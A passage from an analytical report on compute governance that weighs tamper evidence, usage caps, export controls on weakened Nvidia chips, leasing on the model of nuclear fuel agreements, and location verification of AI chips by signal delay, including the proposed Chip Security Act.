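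These additions would make a single mathematical discovery much less damaging and would take up little space on the chip, but the designer has to include them before manufacture. A chip authority that started with only elliptic-curve blocks, because they were the simplest, could not add the others to chips it had already supplied.

### Would evidence of tampering be enough?

In response to the problem of state attackers, Ansari argues that the lock does not have to be unbreakable. Against firms and covert groups, it only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, it should be tamper-evident, meaning an attack leaves signs that an inspector can find later. Ansari compares this with the IAEA, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a government from misusing its nuclear material but try to make sure others find out if it does.

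Tamper evidence is a lower standard than tamper-proofing, which O'Gara and colleagues define as making tampering impossible for every relevant attacker. It also differs from a tamper-respondent system, such as the key-erasing enclosure around the guarantee processor. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips.

Random inspections would make large-scale tampering with individual chips risky for a state that wanted to hide it. Suppose a country holds 100,000 chips and secretly alters 10,000 of them. An inspector who examines 29 chips chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the inspector recognises only half of the altered chips, a sample of 59 gives the same chance of catching one. If the country altered only 1,000 chips, about 300 examinations would give that chance, provided the inspector recognised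 every altered chip. That is few enough that the authority could accept destroying the chips it examined.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can choose from all the chips. The holder might keep altered chips elsewhere, so the authority would need a reliable register and would have to treat missing chips as a violation. Ansari notes that AI chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up.

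Seals and sensors for AI chips also need a lot of development. O'Gara and colleagues explain that most research on tamper protection has covered small, low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip uses hundreds of watts and its enclosure has to let the heat out. Even if each chip's enclosure gave only one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day. Inspectors might start to dismiss alarms, and a holder could blame real damage on faulty sensors.

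A more basic weakness of tamper evidence is that it works best against the attacks that spread most slowly. Physical alteration leaves marks, but it has to be repeated on every chip. A holder who forged licences with a stolen key or a broken signature method would not have to touch the hardware, so inspectors could examine every chip and find all the seals intact. A weakness hidden at the factory would also leave no signs of later interference, because the chip would have arrived with it.

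The authority could partly close this gap by having each chip keep a protected record of its total use. Inspectors could then compare that record with the licences the authority had issued and identify a chip that had done, say, twice its permitted work. But the record would have to survive the attack that defeated the limit, so it should not depend on the same key, software or circuit. Ansari's case for tamper evidence is persuasive for physical attacks, but against shared flaws, tamper evidence would need to be combined with an independent record.

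Inspection also depends on the holder's consent. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. A country that expelled the inspectors of its AI chips would no longer need to hide its tampering, and could put every laboratory it had to work on removing the limit. Only the chips' resistance to tampering would then slow it down.

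## Would a limited chip still serve the forbidden work?

A country does not need to remove a usage limit if its chips can do the forbidden work with the limit on. No complete prototype of the proposed designs exists to test, so the nearest real case is a series of weakened AI chips that Nvidia made for China from 2022, after the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips. The company made each weakened chip slower in some respect so that it fell outside US export rules, but the chips could not detect what they were being used for.

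### The A800, H800 and H20

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to export powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992.

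The A800 and H800 were versions of Nvidia's A100 and H100 with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell these versions in China without an export licence.

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 |
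| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 |

The 2022 rule had some logic, since large training runs depend on fast links, but 400 gigabytes a second is still fast, and engineers can often hide a delay by giving a chip other work while it waits for data. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link threshold, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800, needed an export licence however slow its links. BIS also added a threshold for performance per area of silicon, to stop buyers getting round the rule by combining many small, efficient chips that each scored below 4,800.

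Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed and scores only 2,368. It keeps the H100's fast links and has faster memory. The chip is poor for training but surprisingly good at running finished models, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each token (a word or a fragment of one). The H20 can do that in about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21, so a single user would get roughly 57 tokens a second from the H20 and 48 from the H100. The H100 is faster when it has to process long requests or serve many users at once, because both need more arithmetic.

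The H20 was therefore fairly close to what a chip authority would want, a chip that runs finished models well and trains new ones badly. This was because its arithmetic was slow relative to its memory, and it required no licence, meter or secret key.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known test of the H800 came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used 2,048 of the chips to train its language model DeepSeek-V3. According to its technical report of December 2024, the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed close to the leading American models of the time.

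The engineers organised the work around the links between chips. DeepSeek-V3 consists largely of specialised parts, called experts, spread over many machines with eight chips each. They allowed each token to go to experts on at most four machines, and scheduled the work so that chips computed while they exchanged data. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15 per cent, for communication. Not all of this was due to the export rule, because unrestricted chips have to communicate too.

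The H800's limit did not stop DeepSeek, but it was mild. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between the eight chips inside each machine by a little over half. Traffic between machines went over separate network equipment at about 50 gigabytes a second for each chip, which is also typical for H100s. DeepSeek-V3 shows that engineers can work around a modest cut in one kind of link. It is weak evidence that they could work around a limit of 1 gigabyte a second on traffic outside a small group of chips.

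DeepSeek-V3 is stronger evidence about caps on computation. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. That is about a thirtieth of the hypothetical chip authority's cap of 10^26 FLOP. At the same speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about four and a half years to reach the cap. The authority would have permitted the run, and the country would still have ended up with a model close to the best in the world.

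Many people misread DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek stated that it covered only the final training run, without the earlier research and experiments. The figure is also an assumed cost of renting the chips, not the cost of buying them.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes DeepSeek's success as a catch-22 for export controls. Either the chip ban worked and leading research does not need American hardware, or the ban failed and DeepSeek obtained illegal chips. (A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.) But the H800 fits neither alternative, because it was American hardware that could legally be sold to China until October 2023. Like reactor-grade plutonium, the limited chip was worse for the purpose than the unrestricted version but still good enough.

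### American rules up to December 2026

American policy on weakened chips has since changed several times. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China should depend on American chips. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, then said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World recounts that this angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and that China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. A chip authority could meet the same resistance if countries saw its limited chips as a way to keep them dependent.

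President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The formal rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them, provided the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory runs below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The score limit is nearly nine times the score of the H20, which the same government had blocked nine months earlier.

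The January rule also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do the testing in the country, and it can't have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. It tests a representative sample from each batch and checks computing speed, memory speed, memory capacity and link speed against the exporter's application. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time. American officials tried to restrict link speed in 2022, but the January rule sets no ceiling on it and only requires exporters to declare it.

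This test resembles measuring the isotopes in a batch of reactor fuel before it leaves the factory. It can establish what the chip can do, but not how the buyer will use it. For that, BIS relies on certifications. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer will screen remote users, and verify that anyone renting out the chips will not pass on models trained on them without permission.

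The American rule also limits quantity. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the processing performance that its maker has shipped to American customers. In 1946 the board also combined quality with quantity, but it set a fixed limit, too little material for a bomb. The American limit rises whenever American customers buy more, and half of a very large number of H200s is enough for very large training runs.

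A ceiling on exported chips also does little if the buyer can rent better ones elsewhere. Ansari notes that export controls alone cannot stop a customer from pooling many weaker chips or using a foreign cloud service. BIS addressed cloud services in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need an export licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though many American companies operating in those countries are exempt. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to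 get round existing restrictions.

A chip authority would need a similar rule. A country with limited chips for its hospitals could otherwise rent unlimited ones from a neighbour.

### Training over slow links

Limits on the links between chips become less effective as engineers find ways to train with less communication. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, and each step takes seconds. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining results. With eight groups, the method did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, although the models were tiny by today's standards.

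A chip authority's limit on communication between groups of chips would slow training much less if the groups exchanged updates less often. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each update uses two bytes per weight, and each group can send 1 gigabyte a second to the outside. An update is then 140 gigabytes and takes 140 seconds to send. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the groups exchange updates after every step, each step takes 150 seconds in total, so training takes 15 times as long. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, communication adds 140 seconds to every 5,000 seconds of computing, a slowdown of less than 3 per cent.

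The size of the groups then matters more than the speed of the links. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model. That is the memory of 14 H100s, so a group of 16 could hold the whole model, but a group of eight would need further tricks that slow training. An authority that wanted its link limit to last would do better to keep the groups small than to make the links between them slower.

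Decentralised training is still far behind the leading edge. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and it used powerful AI chips in different places, not weak ones. People short of good chips have already had a strong incentive to improve these methods. But companies with fast links have had little reason to develop them, and a strict link limit would give a whole country a reason to do so.

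### How a fixed cap ages

A cap on computation has a different weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer FLOPs. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) measured this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, so the computation needed for a given result halved roughly every 13 months.

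Most of that gain came from data, which anyone can copy and chips can't restrict. The experiment was ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 FLOP, and results may differ at the larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Small experiments may therefore understate how fast a high cap loosens. By the same reasoning, a holder confined to small runs would benefit less from the leading companies' discoveries.

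Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. The chip authority never changes its cap of 10^26 FLOP, and a country has the 10,000 chips of the earlier example:

| Years after the cap is set | Computation for an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP | Time on 10,000 chips | What the cap is worth in first-year FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 41 weeks | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 21 weeks | 2 × 10^26 |
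| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10 weeks | 4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 5 weeks | 8 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9 days | 3.2 × 10^27 |

Even if the meters work perfectly, the computation needed for the forbidden ability falls below the cap almost at once, and after five years it is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took. An ability that first took ten times the cap falls below it after about three years and four months.

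Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise such thresholds regularly. They suggest testing new models on a broad range of tasks and adjusting the cap whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. Because such tests are imprecise, they would add a large safety margin. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

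But the pressure has been to raise real thresholds. Ansari notes that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. An authority that wants to keep a certain dangerous ability out of reach has to lower its cap every year. If it only wants to keep holders of limited chips behind the leaders, it can raise the cap as the leaders advance. The authority would have to decide which of these it was promising, because "no large training runs" could mean either.

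With operating licences, the authority could lower the cap on chips already in use by signing smaller allowances. It could not lower a ceiling fixed in the hardware. Smaller allowances might not hurt the hospitals much, because running a model of a given ability gets cheaper, by 98 per cent a year according to Astral Codex Ten. The hospitals could keep the service they had, but they might not be able to run the larger models that hospitals elsewhere were adopting.

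### The recent pace

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted text at the end of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It tested them on text from its own code that they had not seen in training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next.

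Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

These figures do not directly measure how quickly a cap on FLOPs loosens, because a model's text prediction can improve through either better methods or more computation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, but calls this unlikely. OpenAI itself says that its sample of unseen text is small.

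The commentator gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump was OpenAI catching up, and the new pace may not last.

Either explanation is a problem for an authority that revises its cap on a schedule. From 2022 to 2025, it would have seen little sign of change in OpenAI's pretraining record, and then, within months, several years' worth of progress at the old rate. A panel that met once a year could easily have revised the cap a year too late.

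### Computing after pretraining

The flat part of OpenAI's record is just as troubling for a cap on large training runs, because the models improved greatly during those years. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two of the company's models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust its weights to favour the successful ones.

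OpenAI published its record to propose that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of this gap from models whose weights anyone can download. Among models equally good at predicting text, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. So a limit on pretraining might only halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

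Reinforcement learning poses a problem for a chip authority because it looks a lot like permitted work. Most of the computing goes into running the model to produce attempts at a task, and only the weight updates are training in the narrow sense. The attempts can also run on separate machines with modest links between them. Chips supplied for running finished models, such as the H20 with its fast memory, would suit this part of the job well.

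A country could also use more computing per answer without changing the model's weights, by letting the model reason at length or by keeping the best of a hundred attempts. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that capability began to rise faster around the time developers adopted long reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One of the four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Extra computing per answer seems to help most where a model can try things out and check the results.

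### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation takes even less computation. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The meters on the developer's chips record only this training, not the far larger computation that produced the strong model.

DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025. It used its reasoning model, R1, to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a demanding mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained through extensive reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent.

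If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them with a model of that size would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/60,000 of the 10^26 cap. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could in principle do this in under seven minutes. Any cap low enough to prevent it would also stop the public services from running.

Distillation still requires a strong model that someone has already trained, and the imitation rarely surpasses it. It would therefore help a country catch up with an ability that others already offered, but not develop a new one. A chip authority could restrict distillation only by controlling access to the strong models themselves, which no limit on the country's own chips would do.

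### Phones and laptops

If ordinary devices could do the forbidden work, limits on AI chips would only shift the work to those devices. Plan A, a 2026 AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to jointly restrain AI development, considers this possibility. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. A government could conceivably link that many devices, but not in secret.

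Plan A would leave existing devices alone. At current growth rates, production of consumer hardware would reach about twice its present level in the mid-2030s. If production was on course to reach that level, governments could cap it through tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both. Redesigned chips would need no cap.

Like any other cap, the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent will become outdated as methods improve. If the computation needed for the same model halved every year, about 1 per cent of today's devices would be enough after three years, even if production did not grow. That is still a huge number of phones, and the slow connections between them would remain a serious obstacle. But better methods could make a redesign necessary well before the mid-2030s.

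Nobody has shown how to redesign a consumer chip in this way. Phones and laptops increasingly run small AI models, and games need fast arithmetic for their graphics, so a manufacturer could not simply remove the circuits that training uses. It could restrict memory and links, as with the chips for China, or try to recognise training and slow it down, as Nvidia did with cryptocurrency mining until miners got round the limit. But a redesigned phone would need much less security than an AI chip, because an attacker would have to unlock millions of phones and get their owners to take part.

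### What a limit still costs its holder

Defenders of such limits can reply that they are useful if they make the forbidden work slower and more expensive. For example, it takes about 67,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 H100s, and at rated power the H20s would draw some 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 5.3 years on 10,000 H20s, compared with 41 weeks on the same number of H100s.

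Better methods would shorten that delay but not eliminate it. If the computation needed for training halved every year, the holder of the H20s would finish soonest by waiting almost two years and then training for about a year and five months, a total of 3.3 years. The holder of the H100s would gain nothing by waiting and would finish in 0.8 years. The weakened chip would thus cause a delay of about two and a half years, compared with four and a half if methods did not improve.

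Chinese companies have behaved as if the limits hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Phenomenal World cites a $1 billion black market in China as a sign that export controls are failing. It is one, but it also suggests that buyers would rather pay smugglers for unrestricted chips than make do with the chips they can buy legally.

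Even so, Chinese developers in 2026 seemed months rather than years from closing the gap. Astral Codex Ten predicted that year that, if trends held, downloadable models, most of them Chinese, would match the capabilities of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within another 6 to 12 months. Chinese developers also have less money to spend than their American rivals, so the chip limits probably explain only part of the gap.

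## What does leasing add to selling?

A chip authority that sold its chips would have little power over a buyer who removed the usage limit or found a way to work within it. If it leased them instead, it would still own them and could ask for them back. Since the 1950s, governments have leased nuclear fuel to other countries, or sold it on condition that the used fuel be returned, with mixed results.

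### American uranium on lease

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful use. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had worked out how to make the material safe to hand over by diluting it in so much liquid that one bomb's worth would fill a supertanker.

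Before the IAEA existed, the United States began leasing uranium directly to other governments. The first agreement, with Turkey in June 1955, became the model for more than twenty others. The Atomic Energy Commission leased uranium enriched to at most 20 per cent for research reactors, and Turkey could hold no more than 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, plus an allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit. The IAEA now considers 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium roughly enough for a bomb. The lease therefore limited both the quality and the quantity of the material, as the 1946 board had wanted.

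Turkey had to return used fuel without altering its form or content, so it could not extract the plutonium. It also had to keep records, report to the Commission every year and let American staff observe the reactor and the leased material.

These terms kept each customer well short of a bomb, but they did not last. Within a few years the United States was supplying some reactors with uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. After Congress allowed private ownership of fissile material in 1964, the government moved from leasing fuel to selling it, and buyers no longer had to return it. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reviewed about 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the country had sent abroad. The programme for taking it back covered only 5,200 kilograms, and the department was likely to recover about half of that.

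Power reactors produce far more plutonium than research reactors, and governments were less willing to give it up. In the talks that created the IAEA, the American negotiator James Wadsworth proposed that countries receiving the agency's help with power reactors surrender their spent fuel to it. According to NuclearPolicy101, India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way.

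One physical recall succeeded in the last days of March 1975, when American technicians removed the fuel from South Vietnam's research reactor at Dalat and flew it out, a month before Saigon fell. But South Vietnam's government was an ally and had consented to the removal. A lessor could not expect consent from a country that was breaking its lease.

### Russian fuel for Bushehr

In February 2005 Russia agreed to supply fuel for the power reactor it was finishing at Bushehr, in Iran, and Iran agreed to send the spent fuel back. This was a sale with a duty to return the spent fuel, though people often call it a lease. Russia delivered the first 82 tonnes, enriched to less than 4 per cent, between December 2007 and January 2008. The reactor began supplying electricity in 2011.

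Under the arrangement, Iran did not need its own enrichment plant to run Bushehr. The arrangement was also supposed to remove the plutonium from Iran. A reactor that size makes roughly a quarter of a tonne of it a year. But spent fuel has to cool for years before anyone can safely move it, so some of the plutonium is always in Iran. By 2025, when Bushehr had been operating for 14 years, neither government had publicly reported a return shipment.

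The contract also covered only Bushehr. Iran went on enriching uranium elsewhere, arguing with some justification that it could not rely on foreign suppliers. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and Iran never received any uranium for its investment in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company. In 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20 per cent, saying that it needed fuel for the Tehran reactor. That may have been a pretext, but the American refusal to supply fuel had made it plausible.

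### Recall, renewal and replacement

A chip authority could put many of a lease's terms into a sales contract. Nvidia already does something similar with neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing. Nvidia can take back chips if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule, according to a report in The Information relayed by *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). It also checks customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

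Recalling leased chips would be physically easy. Ten thousand H100s, in servers of eight, weigh about 160 tonnes, which two large cargo planes could carry. But the lessor would need the holder to let it in to collect them. If a government refused, owning the chips would give the lessor a legal claim and a reason for sanctions, but wouldn't by itself get them back.

**Refusing to renew** the lease works without the holder's cooperation if the chips need operating licences, because the chips stop when the last licence runs out. If the holder has already removed the limit, the authority can only withhold new chips, which hurts the holder gradually. The price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, after three years a rival with access to new chips would get nearly three times as much computing for the same money.

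A refusal to supply also works badly if another supplier steps in. An American law of 1978 cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station, and France took over the supply a few years later. A chip authority would have the same problem if a country outside the agreement made good AI chips.

A lease is probably most useful for **replacing old chips**. Suppose a country needs 10,000 working chips and replaces them every three years. If it buys them, it may keep the old ones, and after six years it could have 30,000 chips, though some would be slow or worn out. If it leases them, it has to return 10,000 old chips to get 10,000 new ones. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took 41 weeks to reach the forbidden 10^26 FLOP, whereas 30,000 equally fast ones would take about 14.

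Regular replacement would also remove chips whose built-in keys or circuits turned out to be flawed. If the authority replaced a third of the chips each year, clearing a bad design from the whole country would take three years. That is slow, but if the chips had been sold, their owner might never give them up.

The authority would have to pay for the chips it owned. Astral Codex Ten gives a price of $40,000 per H100, so 10,000 chips would cost $400 million and a million would cost $40 billion. The authority would recover the money through rent, but it would bear the loss if a country refused to return the chips.

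**Inspection rights** can come with a sale too, but a lessor still owns the chips, so it can take them away and destroy them in tests without compensating anyone.

### Selling access instead of chips

The authority could also keep the chips in its own data centres and let countries use them over a network. The countries would never have a chip to take apart, and the authority could cut off their access immediately. This resembles the 1946 board's plan to generate about half of all atomic power in plants that the Atomic Development Authority would own.

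The protection depends on where the data centre is. A government could seize one on its own territory. The 1946 planners recognised the same risk for the Authority's plants and proposed to spread them among countries. If the data centre were abroad, the customer's hospital records would have to leave the country, and a broken cable or a political quarrel could interrupt the service.

Renting does not reveal what customers are doing either, although the owner of a data centre can collect better evidence than a chip's meter provides. Faisal reports that the American rule of November 2026 applies to overseas data centres once they supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is about 760 H100s.

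### Finding a chip by signal delay

An authority can't recall or inspect chips if it doesn't know where they are. The US government has this problem with chips that American companies have sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

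Satellite positioning works poorly for chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative is to measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
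2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies it, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time that has passed.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 450 kilometres, since the signal has to travel there and back. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. Servers in several places would narrow the area further.

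The holder of a chip can slow a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could result from smuggling or a congested network. This check needs a live connection, whereas someone could carry an operating licence to the chip on a storage device.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the method is also accurate only to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best and cannot show who is using a chip. The article relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. One way would be to extract the chip's secret key and use it in a device there to answer the location checks.

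These weaknesses matter more when leasing to a government than when catching smugglers. A circle with a radius of 32 kilometres covers more than 3,000 square kilometres, about twice the area of Greater London. Signal delay could show that a country had not passed its chips to a distant neighbour, but not that the chips were still in the hospitals' data centre rather than in a secret one across town.

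### What CSET found

The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared physical inspections, video inspections, mailing chips in, inventory software, and locating chips remotely. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

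In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. They recommend using signal delay to find suspicious cases and sending inspectors to investigate.

CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

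CSET also wants one body to be responsible for tracking where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. This is awkward when chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, but a lessor would need to keep track of its chips anyway. CSET proposes that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

A chip authority could combine the two systems by renewing a chip's operating licence only if the chip had responded from the right area. A smuggler who kept a chip from responding would then lose the use of it. A state that had already removed the usage limit could do the same and lose nothing, though a group of chips that all stopped responding would at least attract attention.

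### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a security mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had diverted them. The original deadline was 180 days. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering and any failure of a mechanism to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

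Commerce could accept periodic audits at the customer's site as the mechanism instead of signal delay. Rehman objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, because a holder who knows the date can move incriminating equipment. This criticism is fair and would apply equally to inspections under a lease. Rehman, who has no legal training, also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes.

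The Chip Security Act would help a lessor find its chips, but it would not provide the operating licences that a chip authority needs. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act* and quotes a clause under which the bill requires no mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Two days earlier Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The combined bill's text was not yet public. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The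 Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65 per cent chance of at least a couple of the measures passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

### Does the industry think it can be done?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

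Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, reports that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he has a stake in the account he gives. The two statements also conflict less than they seem to, because a company can believe it can build something and still not want a law that requires it to.

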